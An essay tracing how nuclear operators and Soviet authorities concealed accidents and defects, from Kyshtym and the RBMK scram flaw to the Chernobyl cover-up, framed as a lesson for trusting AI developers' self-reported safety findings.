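# How nuclear operators concealed accidents and defects, and what it means for trusting AI developers' safety reports

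## Operators, regulators and the interest they share in safety

A nuclear operator is the company or state body that runs a reactor and inspects it day to day. A regulator is the public authority that licenses operators and checks their work. Since the 1950s, operators in the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, the United States and several other countries have hidden accidents, cracked components or unfavourable estimates of earthquake risk from regulators and the public, and sometimes from their own head offices. Their record is relevant to any hazardous technology whose developer is also the main source of evidence about its safety. Artificial intelligence is a recent example, because the companies that build AI models also test them and decide which results to publish.

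The concealment is puzzling because a reactor accident can ruin the operator. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. In the year to March 2026, TEPCO recorded another 913.8 billion yen of disaster losses and 82.7 billion yen of compensation, and made a net loss of 454.2 billion yen despite an operating profit of 337.6 billion. Jiji Press, in *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026), attributed the loss to the cost of decommissioning the wrecked plant.

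An accident at one operator's plant also hurts other operators. After Fukushima, Japanese utilities shut down undamaged reactors across the country, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) describes their return to service as slow. TEPCO restarted the first of the seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the opposite coast, in January 2026, after nearly 15 years (American Nuclear Society, *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6*, 2026).

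In the United States, a statute makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident. According to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, each large reactor carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damages from one accident exceed that sum, the owners of all 95 participating reactors owe up to about $158 million per reactor. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the American industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, describes this mutual dependence well. Operators have strong reasons to want both their own reactors and their competitors' to be safe, but some have hidden facts on which safety depends.

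### How a reactor works and what an outage costs

Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets stacked in thin metal tubes. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor is critical when this reaction sustains itself, with each split leading on average to exactly one more. Criticality is the normal state of a running reactor, but it is dangerous when unplanned, for instance in a reactor that the staff believe is shut down.

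Control rods regulate the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Operators withdraw the rods to start the reactor and insert them to stop it. In an emergency shutdown, the rods go in within seconds and end the chain reaction.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and go on releasing energy. This heat is at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power, and after some hours still around 1 per cent. In a large reactor that is tens of megawatts, so water has to keep flowing over the fuel long after shutdown. If the flow fails for long enough, the fuel overheats, its metal tubes break open and it may melt. The containment, a heavy steel or concrete structure around the reactor, should hold the radioactive material if the fuel and the cooling system have both failed.

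Much of this equipment does nothing visible on an ordinary day. A reactor with a cracked pipe or a leaking containment can produce electricity normally for years, and the defect matters only when something else goes wrong. People outside the plant therefore cannot tell from its smooth running whether it has such defects.

Repairs often require shutting down the reactor, which is expensive because most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Costs in Context* notes that an unplanned shutdown also forces the owner to buy replacement power to meet its contracts. Jiji Press reported in *Biz Uncertainty to Remain at TEPCO after Possible N-Plant Restart* (2025) that TEPCO expected the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to improve its profits by about 100 billion yen a year, which works out to about 270 million yen for each idle day. World Nuclear News, in *Tepco restarts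 Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, attributes the same sum to just two of the plant's seven reactors.

American estimates can look much lower. The NRC calculated that a one-day outage in 2020 would cost at most about $69,000 at any reactor it modelled, but it counted only the rise in the regional price of electricity, not the owner's lost sales. The reactor with the highest cost can produce about 29,000 megawatt-hours a day, which would sell for about $1.2 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

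### Who learns of a defect, and in what order

Plant staff or contractors, such as the technicians a reactor's manufacturer sends to examine welds during a shutdown, are usually the first to know about a problem. They tell a supervisor, who may tell the plant's management, who may tell head office. The regulator normally hears after that, and other operators, foreign governments and the public hear last. At each step, someone has to decide to pass the news on. In Japan, local government also has a say in restarts. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's restart moved forward only after the governor of Niigata Prefecture announced in November 2025 that he would tolerate it.

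Operators do most of the inspecting themselves, partly because they are responsible for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, places the prime responsibility on whoever runs the installation. Tokai University's *Safety Fundamentals* (2025), teaching slides on those standards, adds that the licence holder cannot delegate this responsibility and that it includes verifying design and quality. If the regulator took over the inspections, it would be less clear who was responsible for the plant. Operators are also better placed to inspect because they have the staff, the instruments and the maintenance history, and control when anyone can reach the equipment.

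The NRC stations resident inspectors at power plants and can fine an operator or suspend its licence. But it lists four ways in which it identifies violations: its own inspections, its own investigations, reports from the licence holder, and allegations from individuals. Some of the operating data in its oversight programme also come through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American operators founded and fund. Much of what a regulator knows therefore consists of self-reported findings, meaning statements about safety for which the party concerned both produces and holds the evidence.

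Insiders who go around their managers give the regulator some of the information it would otherwise lack. The NRC receives roughly 300 allegations a year, about 70 per cent of them from current or former employees of operators and contractors. It has substantiated about a fifth of all allegations, or roughly 60 a year, though those it could not substantiate may still be true.

Safety information passes through more organisations before it reaches people abroad. The IAEA notes that each country regulates its own nuclear industry even though radiation crosses borders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences surveyed past accidents and found that the industry has learned from them only inconsistently, especially across national boundaries. An operator in another country that uses the same model of pump may have the most urgent need to know about a defect but no way to find out.

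### Four forms of concealment

Concealment means keeping a known safety problem from someone who needs or is entitled to know about it. It can take the form of silence, delay, selective reporting or falsification, and one invented case can illustrate all four. During a planned outage in March, a technician examines ten welds in a cooling pipe and finds a crack six millimetres deep in one of them. Under the rules, the operator must promptly report any crack deeper than three millimetres.

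If the plant manager reads the technician's note and files nothing, he conceals the crack. He also conceals it if he waits to report it until November, after the reactor has run through the summer and a repair crew has replaced the weld. Even if his report is accurate in every detail, the regulator has lost the chance to decide whether the reactor should run with the crack.

Selective reporting means submitting only the favourable part of what the operator measured or calculated. For example, the manager sends in correct figures for the nine sound welds but leaves out the tenth. An operator can do the same with forecasts by calculating the strongest likely earthquake five times and submitting only the mildest result. Falsification means writing or submitting something untrue, as when the manager changes six millimetres to two or alters the date of the inspection.

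In practice, one form of concealment leads to another. If a manager stays silent about a crack in March, a different technician may find it at the next inspection and ask why the file does not mention it. The manager must then admit the earlier silence or alter a record.

None of this covers ignorance or honest error. If nobody examined the tenth weld, the operator does not know of the crack and cannot conceal it. If a badly calibrated instrument showed two millimetres and the technician wrote down two, the record is wrong but she did not falsify it. In a newsletter from about 2003, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the industry's international body, gave examples of error at well-performing plants that had to close for a year or longer after events. Warning signs had been available, and investigators usually found that senior managers had missed or overlooked them.

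The boundary is harder to draw when a manager suspects a crack and cancels the inspection to avoid finding it. He doesn't know that there is a crack, only that he has grounds to suspect one, but if he certifies that the inspection took place, he commits falsification. People within a company also know different things. Plant staff may hide a defect from head office, whose executives then assure the regulator in good faith that the plant has no problems. Anyone who claims that "the operator knew" therefore has to establish which people knew, and when.

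### Wanting safety and wanting disclosure

The manager in the example can want the reactor to be safe without wanting other people to learn how it might fail. Suppose he judges that the cracked weld will hold for another year and schedules a repair for the next planned outage. He is spending money to make the pipe safe, but he doesn't want the regulator to hear about the crack, because the regulator might disagree with him and order an immediate repair. If he is right, his silence causes no physical harm and avoids weeks of lost sales, but if he is wrong, nobody who could have corrected him knows about the crack.

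Other operators also have divided interests. If their pipes came from the same supplier, they want to hear about a crack at another plant, but they lose if newspapers report it, since public alarm and new inspection orders would affect their plants too. Disclosure that stays within the industry suits them best.

Regulators can face a similar conflict, especially when the same authority also promotes nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so that no official would have to weigh a safety finding against the industry's growth. Such independence is a matter of degree, and an executive order in February 2025 reduced the NRC's by ending its planned rules' exemption from White House review.

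### Peer review and safeguards

The industry's remedy is peer review, in which staff from other operators inspect a plant and usually keep the results confidential. American operators founded INPO for this purpose in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide founded WANO after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986. Peter Prozesky of WANO told Nuclear Engineering International in *Building on the past* that membership is voluntary but every commercial operator belongs. WANO writes on its page *Peer Review* that it reviews each plant every four years, with a follow-up halfway between reviews, and reports on the plant's strengths and weaknesses.

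Weak plants face considerable pressure that the public doesn't see. WANO gives each plant's chief executive a confidential numerical rating of the plant, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session in which INPO ranks American plants from best to worst in front of the assembled chief executives. INPO's evaluations also affect what its members pay for insurance.

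In its part of the NRC report, INPO defends the secrecy of its reviews. INPO says its reviewers depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who speak frankly only if they trust the reviewers to use the information privately and constructively. This is plausible, because an engineer who expects his words to be published will choose them carefully. But the secrecy also means that the public learns nothing from the reviews. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) confirms that non-members have no access to its database of results. The IAEA runs a more open programme, which measures plants against its published safety standards, and summarises the results in *OSART Mission Highlights 2016–2018*.

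Confidentiality helps staff who want to talk, but it does little to stop a manager who has decided to deceive reviewers, because reviewers rely largely on what their hosts show and tell them. When its reviewers discover a violation, INPO's rule is to alert the operator first and, if the operator doesn't report it, to make sure the NRC finds out.

Unlike safety regulation, nuclear safeguards inspections start from the premise that a state might be diverting nuclear material. *Diversion and non compliance* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2022) defines diversion as using material pledged to peaceful use for a prohibited purpose, such as making weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Nonproliferation Policy Education Center) reports that the governing IAEA document aims to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early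 detection. A state declares what material it holds, and IAEA inspectors then count and measure the material themselves, a role the IAEA compares to an auditor's.

An auditor does not have to suspect the client. The IAEA has argued that independent verification must take priority but does not require an adversarial relationship with states. It expects very few states, if any, to need deterring, but its inspectors still do not base their conclusions on a state's good faith.

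Safety inspectors cannot adopt this method in full. A state declares how much uranium it has, and inspectors can check what they find against that figure, but they have no comparable record of the cracks in a plant. To find cracks, they need help from the people who work beside the pipes every day, and those people would tell them less if they were treated as suspects.

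## Soviet reactor accidents kept secret before 1986

In the Soviet Union, the state owned the nuclear plants, the institutes that designed them, the regulator and the newspapers. When officials classified an accident, they hid it from almost everyone outside their chain of command, including people who ran the same equipment elsewhere.

### The waste explosion at Kyshtym

Mayak, a plutonium factory in a closed town in the Urals, stored liquid waste in steel tanks. The waste kept producing heat and needed constant cooling. One tank's cooling failed, the contents dried out, and on 29 September 1957 the remaining salts exploded. The blast threw out about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90% of it fell near the tank, and the wind carried the rest north-east over farms and villages. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years. Mayak's town was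 not on public maps, so the disaster was named after a neighbouring town, Kyshtym.

According to UNITED24 Media's *Chornobyl's Secret Files Show the Disaster Was Even Worse Than We Thought*, the authorities had ignored cooling problems and then classified the whole incident. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in *New Scientist* in November 1976, apparently assuming that Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. Soon afterwards Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, reported driving through the area in 1960, past empty land and signs telling drivers not to stop.

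Medvedev found stronger evidence in Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had published many papers on how radioactive strontium moves through lakes, soil and animals, without naming the place or explaining how the strontium got there. The species they listed pointed to the Urals, and the contaminated lakes were too large for a deliberate experiment. He set out this reasoning in *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (1979).

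The CIA had received reports of an accident years before Medvedev's article, but it released documents about them only in 1977, after a Freedom of Information Act request. Critics of nuclear power suspected that the agency had wanted to spare the American industry bad publicity. That is possible, but the agency may also have been protecting its sources. Its silence kept a safety warning from other countries. Britain stored similar waste in cooled tanks at Windscale, and the head of its atomic authority did not believe that such a tank had exploded.

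### Leningrad Unit 1 in 1975

The next major accident involved the first large RBMK reactor, at the Leningrad plant. In an RBMK, water flows through more than 1,600 vertical channels in a stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The water removes heat and absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the water boils, the chain reaction can speed up, which produces more heat and more steam.

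The reactivity of a chain reaction is ρ = (k − 1)/k, where k is the average number of further splits each split causes. It is zero when power is steady and positive when power is growing. A small fraction of the neutrons, β, emerges after a delay of seconds. While ρ is below β, growth depends on these late neutrons and is slow enough for control rods to manage. Above β, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that losing all the water from an RBMK would lower reactivity by 2β with fresh fuel, but raise it by 4β to 5β once the reactor had settled into normal refuelling.

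On 30 November 1975, the staff at Leningrad Unit 1 were raising power after a shutdown. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they had withdrawn most of the control rods to compensate. An RBMK core is nearly 12 metres wide, and its distant parts behave almost like separate reactors, so one region can overheat while the rest looks normal. Power rose unevenly, fuel in one region overheated, and a channel burst.

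Soviet engineers later said that the investigators had recommended making the reactor less sensitive to steam and giving it a faster shutdown system. The designers made only very limited changes. Plants received both improvements after 1986, and the IAEA notes that some of the measures taken then had seemed necessary earlier.

One lesson from the Leningrad accident did reach the other plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the authorities then added limits on the operating reactivity margin to the regulations. This margin is the absorbing power that the rods in the core still provide, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. An RBMK normally ran with a margin of 28 to 32 rods. Below 26, the staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down.

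The staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere took this to be a rule about keeping power evenly distributed. They did not know that withdrawing rods also made the reactor more sensitive to steam. They also did not treat the margin as an urgent safety reading. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

The Chernobyl staff did not know what had happened at Leningrad, which the IAEA attributes to poor communication between operating organisations. Some of this may have been due to neglect rather than deliberate concealment. Either way, the staff had a limit to obey but could not judge how dangerous it was to break it.

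### The burst channel at Chernobyl Unit 1

On 9 September 1982, staff at Chernobyl Unit 1 started the reactor for a trial run after an overhaul. At 20 per cent of full power, one of its 1,640 channels burst. Reports by the KGB, the Soviet security service, describe events over the following weeks. The KGB watched the plant and answered to neither the nuclear industry nor the regulator.

Vakulenko, the KGB's chief for the Kiev region, wrote the first report to Moscow and Kiev the next day. *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl Nuclear Power* (Vakulenko, 1982) said that the repair would take five days and that the accident had not badly contaminated the plant. By 13 September the estimate was ten days, according to *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB*, Tykhyy's English summary of documents that Ukraine's security service published in 2001. The plant's director,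 Viktor Bryukhanov, and its chief engineer still maintained that the fuel's metal casing was intact and that no contamination had occurred.

Measurements contradicted them within a day. The KGB's *Informational Message for 14 September 1982* (1982), a daily bulletin for the Ukrainian party leadership, reported radiation levels of up to 100 times the permitted limit in some unused rooms of the plant. Radioactive steam also escaped through the ventilation pipe in the rain and contaminated an area of about 250 metres. Outdoor levels were below the limit, and workers rinsed the ground or covered it with earth and leaves. The bulletin ends by assuring the party that the KGB was working to prevent "panic, provocative rumors".

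Some later accounts make the release sound worse than the bulletin does. LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* reports the hundredfold excess in the surrounding towns and villages, but the bulletin reports it inside the plant.

The contamination had spread further than the September bulletin indicated. By the end of October, two groups of experts had surveyed the area. A nuclear industry commission traced contamination up to 14 kilometres from the plant, but found that radioactivity in the air and on the ground had returned to levels normal for the plant's operation. It concluded that the population needed no special protection. Scientists from the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences were more worried. Near a village 5 kilometres away, they found "hot" particles, specks with activity hundreds of times above the permitted level, and warned that these could have serious or even lethal consequences.

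The head of the Ukrainian Communist Party received a similar report on 5 November, marked top secret and for him personally, which added that there was no panic. Jones (2019), in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?*, found that the KGB wanted the area studied further without the public knowing. As a result, villagers could not decide for themselves whether to avoid the contaminated ground, and independent scientists could not check which group was right.

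A KGB report of October 1984 attributed the accident to too little cooling water in the channel. More than 200 tonnes of water had entered the graphite. Anyone running an RBMK could have used this information, but the IAEA concluded that the accident, like the one at Leningrad, led at most to very limited changes in design or practice.

### The positive scram effect

During an emergency shutdown, or scram, an RBMK's control rods could briefly speed up the chain reaction before they stopped it, because of the graphite attached to them.

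Each control rod had an absorbing section and, linked below it, a length of graphite called a displacer. When staff withdrew the absorber upwards, the displacer followed it into the core and kept water out of the space. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reactor wasted fewer neutrons and the rod had a greater effect when staff lowered it again.

The displacer was shorter than the core, however. With the rod fully withdrawn, about 4.5 metres of graphite sat in the middle of a core 7 metres high, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. If someone then triggered a scram, the following happened:

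1. The whole assembly began to move down. The absorber entered at the top edge of the core, where it had little effect at first.
2. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the column of water. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, reactivity rose there.
3. A rod needed 18 seconds to travel all the way in. At that average speed, the graphite would take about three seconds to clear the bottom water.
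4. During those seconds, the lower part of the core could gain power. The extra heat could turn more water into steam and raise reactivity further.
5. Only as the absorber moved deeper did the rod reduce reactivity through the core as a whole.

If only a few rods were fully withdrawn, the rods already in the core would limit the effect. The effect became dangerous when nearly all the rods were at the top and were inserted together, especially if the power was divided between the upper and lower halves of the core. The rule on the reactivity margin gave only partial protection, because a safe shutdown also depended on where the absorbers were. The Chernobyl staff believed that 15 equivalent rods were enough in any arrangement.

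Engineers identified the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a new RBMK plant in Lithuania. This time the chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said design changes would correct the problem. His organisation also announced it would restrict the complete withdrawal of rods. According to the IAEA, he made no such changes, the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended, and nobody imposed the restriction.

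The designer had told others about the danger, but they later lost sight of it, apparently because many people believed that the conditions needed to trigger it would never occur. The organisations that received the warning could easily let it lapse. In December 1984, a Soviet council on nuclear power approved proposals to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with safety standards, but its expert commissions ignored some of the reactor characteristics that mattered in 1986.

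### What the KGB knew about the plant

The KGB had monitored the Chernobyl plant since construction began. According to LB.ua, the KGB had 17 agents and 58 informants there. The agents looked for saboteurs and politically suspect workers, but they also reported bad concrete, poor welding and faulty equipment. In 1976 the plant received defective pipes for its water system, and its director, Viktor Bryukhanov, sent them to the assembly workshop instead of returning them to the factory. The KGB informed the regional party committee, but the plant then received more defective pipes.

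Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later leader of the Soviet Union, wrote in a February 1979 letter that departures from the design at Chernobyl could lead to accidents. He listed cracked concrete and damaged waterproofing, which could let radioactive material escape. Jones observes that Andropov named several of the officials responsible but did not recommend repairs.

The plant's operating record was also poor. Between 1977 and 1981 it had 29 emergency shutdowns, and the KGB attributed 8 to the staff and the rest to technical causes. In October 1981 the KGB wrote that the control equipment was too unreliable for a nuclear plant, and that complaints to the industry's managers and to Hydroproekt, the institute that designed the plant, had brought no solution. In December 1982 a broken generator blade forced Unit 3 to shut down, and a month later water leaked into the control system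 of Unit 1.

By May 1983, a KGB officer in Moscow was describing the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants as extremely dangerous, according to the summary in the Digital Archive's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident, 1986*. According to an October 1984 report, if one of the main pipes in Chernobyl's Units 1 and 2 broke, the safety systems would not contain the escaping coolant, and radioactivity would contaminate the area. Cooling for the main circulation pumps was about 39 per cent below the required level. The KGB had formally warned the plant's managers in August, but they had not carried out the necessary measures. Hydroproekt had received comments based on experience with Unit 1 but ignored them even in the design of Units 5 and 6, which were still under construction.

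When Ukraine's security service released more of the files, it also drew attention to "emergencies" at Units 3 and 4 in 1984 (NDTV, 2021). The evidence so far points to structural damage rather than reactor accidents. In August 1984 the KGB told the regional party committee about damage to load-bearing parts of Unit 3's reactor building. UNITED24 Media quotes a KGB report on an emergency situation at Units 3 and 4, which describes cracked floor slabs and shifting beams and panels.

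The plant's managers and designers also knew about many of the defects recorded in the files. But neighbouring residents knew nothing, and the control-room staff had no access to the wider record. When the KGB studied the planned reactors in 1971, it found that even Ukraine's energy ministry had little more than published information and no experience of running a nuclear plant. Organisations in Moscow held the detailed safety information.

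The archive may also make the KGB look better than it was, because, as Tykhyy points out, the security service itself selected the published documents. According to the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019), the KGB's chairman complained after the 1986 explosion that local officers had failed to inform the centre about problems at the plant. His complaint does not fit well with the image of a service that had warned everyone and been ignored.

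### Secrecy and the rival explanations of 1986

The argument that secrecy contributed to the Chernobyl disaster rests mainly on the earlier accident at Leningrad Unit 1. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl Unit 4 ran a test with almost all the control rods withdrawn and the reactivity margin below the limit of 15 rods. An emergency shutdown then probably helped turn this dangerous state into an explosion. If the staff had known how the Leningrad accident happened, they would have had a better reason to stop, but it is less clear that they would have stopped in time, because they probably did not know the margin during the critical minutes.

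The Ignalina finding is harder to explain by secrecy, because the people with the authority to change the rods knew of the defect and had told the plants. Jones treats human error as the primary cause of the Chernobyl disaster, while the IAEA came to give more weight to the reactor's design without excusing the staff. Neither explains why the designers had not acted.

Part of the danger came from efforts to save money on fuel. In a 1991 report that the IAEA reprinted, a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg traced the reactor's sensitivity to steam to the wish to burn more of each fuel load. New reactors started with extra absorbers in the core, which plants removed as the fuel aged. At Leningrad Unit 1, measurements that began in 1973 showed that the void coefficient, which measures this sensitivity, rose from −0.22β with 211 extra absorbers to +5.1β with 32.

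When planners compared three designs for Chernobyl, the RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, but the ministries chose it because its equipment was easier to obtain. Jones concludes from a KGB review of reactor manufacturing that production schedules took priority over safety.

Protecting the design institutes' prestige is a plausible motive for the secrecy, but the evidence in the documents is mostly indirect. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations and get each one approved. The safety report for Units 3 and 4, which state authorities approved in 1975, listed none, but Shteynberg's commission later found several. Because the report omitted these departures, nobody devised measures to compensate for them.

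The RBMK's design documents also gave the void coefficient as negative, but the commission found that the designers had expected a high positive value in normal operation. If both statements are correct, the documents concealed what the designers knew. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so a regulator who exposed this would have embarrassed his own superiors.

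Slow engineering can explain why new rods had not arrived by April 1986, since replacing them in the fifteen operating RBMKs would have required design work, manufacturing and shutdowns. But it does not explain well why there was no restriction on rod withdrawal, which required only a change to the operating instructions and perhaps some loss of fuel efficiency. After the explosion, the authorities introduced better rods, extra absorbers and a faster shutdown system, so Soviet engineers were capable of fixing the problem.

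Secrecy therefore explains why the defects survived better than it explains how they arose. The IAEA judged that independent reviewers would surely have found the design faults. Soviet engineers had already found the fault in the rods, but independent reviewers could have kept asking when the promised correction would come. They could also have challenged the belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise, by pointing out that Leningrad Unit 1 was damaged while most of its rods were withdrawn.

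## What Soviet authorities withheld after the Chernobyl explosion

Chernobyl's Unit 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Soviet officials misled the public about the accident for years, but in the first hours many of them had false information themselves. Notes and minutes of the leadership's meetings have since become public, so researchers can often compare what officials said with what they knew.

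### The first two days

Bryukhanov, the plant's director, signed an accident report some time after 10:00 that morning, according to the Wilson Center. The report, *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (1986), described a collapsed roof, collapsed upper walls and a fire that firefighters had put out by 06:00. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, got his information from Bryukhanov and told colleagues that the reactor was undamaged, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

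The energy ministry repeated the error in an urgent report to the party leadership, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Makukhin, 1986). It said that staff were cooling the core, which the explosion had in fact destroyed, and that the health ministry saw no need to evacuate anyone. Bryukhanov may have believed that the reactor had survived, but he had poor grounds for this, since hot graphite and fuel from the core had landed on neighbouring roofs.

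The first radiation readings were also far too low. In *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*, the KGB's regional chief, Bykhov (1986), reported 20 to 25 microroentgens per second at the plant, or at most 0.09 roentgens an hour. Two days later Dolgikh put the level near the reactor at 1,000 roentgens, presumably per hour, enough to give a fatal dose in about half an hour. The two men may have been describing different spots, but most of the plant's working dosimeters also could not show more than 3.6 roentgens an hour. Serafim Vorobyov, the plant's civil defence chief, later said that his instrument, which measured up to 200, had gone off the scale and that Bryukhanov refused to believe him.

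Even the low readings called for action. Bykhov gave 4 to 14 microroentgens per second for Pripyat, the plant's town of about 45,000 people, and the lower figure is around a thousand times natural background. Yet people in the area celebrated weddings that day and children played outside, as Gorbachev complained to colleagues in July, according to his aide's notes (Chernyaev (1986), in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*). The plant's Units 1 and 2 kept running until early on 27 April.

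A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, flew in on 26 April and found conditions much worse than reported. Buses began evacuating Pripyat's residents at about 14:00 on 27 April, some 36 hours after the explosion. Officials told them they would be away for a few days. Much of the delay was due to ignorance, though some of that ignorance came from a reluctance to believe high radiation readings. But ignorance does not explain why the authorities told the rest of the country nothing for another day after evacuating the town.

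### Forsmark and the first announcement

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the accident on 28 April. Its minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), show that members knew of the evacuation and of 130 people with radiation poisoning. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, nearly 500 kilometres away, on 27 April.

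Gorbachev wanted to issue a statement quickly, and several Politburo members agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked for wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic.

That same day, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden noticed signs of radioactive contamination. They ruled out their own reactors as the source, and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. According to *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, a translated Belarusian news article, Swedish diplomats learned nothing in Moscow until Sweden threatened to submit an official request to the IAEA, which forced the Soviet government to report the accident. But nobody mentions Sweden in the minutes, so the leaders may have decided to make an announcement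 before the Swedes asked, although the pressure could still have affected its timing.

Soviet television broadcast the statement that evening. In a few sentences it reported that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that victims were receiving help and that the government had set up a commission. It gave no date for the accident, no radiation levels and no advice, and it did not mention the evacuation. The leadership had all of this information except the advice, which its own scientists could have provided.

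Information also failed to reach other parts of the government. In July Gorbachev asked why news of the radioactive cloud had first come from the Swedes. Yuri Izrael, head of the state weather and radiation monitoring service, replied that the Ukrainian government had received a report at 11:20 on the Saturday of the explosion. The Belarusian party leader, Nikolai Slyunkov, said his republic had received nothing, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Belarus lies just north of the plant, and much of the fallout landed there.

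### From May Day to Gorbachev's address

By 29 April, Soviet leaders had been told how severe the accident was. Vorotnikov (1986), in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, recorded Dolgikh calling the situation catastrophic and the reactor practically destroyed. The fuel was still getting hotter, and the scientist Anatoly Aleksandrov warned of another explosion if it melted through into the water below. In a public statement that day, the government claimed that the radiation situation had stabilised.

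The same statement reported two deaths, which was correct at the time. American intelligence analysts called the figure preposterous, partly because they assumed about 100 people had been near the reactor. Soviet authorities had been silent for two days and then made several misleading statements, so foreign governments had little reason to believe even an accurate number.

Kyiv held its May Day parade on 1 May, with children among the marchers, although the wind had begun to carry radioactive material towards the city. Who insisted on holding it remains in dispute. Local officials knew of a danger. *Some First Priority Questions in connection with the Situation in the Region* (Serdyuk, 1986), a 29 April memo to Ukraine's party leadership, listed sixty beds in Kyiv for possible radiation patients. The KGB kept a graph of radiation levels at a Kyiv institute from 30 April to 2 May. Most marchers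 probably received a small dose from a few hours outdoors, but officials withheld the readings marchers needed to judge that for themselves.

Over the following days, the authorities became more open with the IAEA while keeping other foreigners out. A KGB notice of 8 May listed measures to stop foreign journalists from gathering information. On 9 May, while the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, was visiting, Moscow offered the agency information about the accident. The next day, the Politburo refused a visit by Sweden's energy minister.

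Gorbachev first spoke about Chernobyl on television on 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. He said that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness, accused Western media of lying and proposed an international early-warning system for accidents. The government maintained that it had released information as soon as it could confirm it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) disputed this in June, citing newly published details that showed the Politburo had more data than it disclosed. *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, had by then admitted that a shortage of information had made the public more anxious.

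### Classified illness and contamination data

On 12 May, two days before Gorbachev's address, the Politburo group managing the accident recorded in a secret protocol that 10,198 people were in hospital for examination and treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Gorbachev's figure was roughly right for diagnosed radiation sickness, but he left out the nearly 10,000 other people in hospital. Many of them were probably there for observation and may not have been ill.

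On 27 June the health ministry's Third Main Directorate, which had advised against evacuation, ordered its staff to classify information about the accident, the results of treatment and the radiation injuries of clean-up workers. As a result, doctors outside the system could not check the official totals, and patients and their families had less evidence for linking a later illness to radiation. The KGB had its own list of what to keep secret about Chernobyl, and the list gave reasons for releasing some items.

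Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, obtained the protocols in 1991. After the failed coup that August, the government banned the Communist Party and deputies gained access to its papers. When she tried to copy the protocols, an official told her to ask permission from the organisation that had classified them, so she used a photocopier at the newspaper *Izvestia*. The contents became public in April 1992, when the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported her charge that the leaders had invented "different categories of truth" for different audiences.

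A protocol of 8 May recorded that the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Yaroshinskaya's most serious accusation is that officials then declared exposed people healthy and discharged them. The timing only partly supports her, because the number of in-patients was still rising four days later. Governments also commonly allow higher doses in an emergency, when evacuation has dangers of its own. The secrecy is harder to defend, because people living under the new limits did not know about them.

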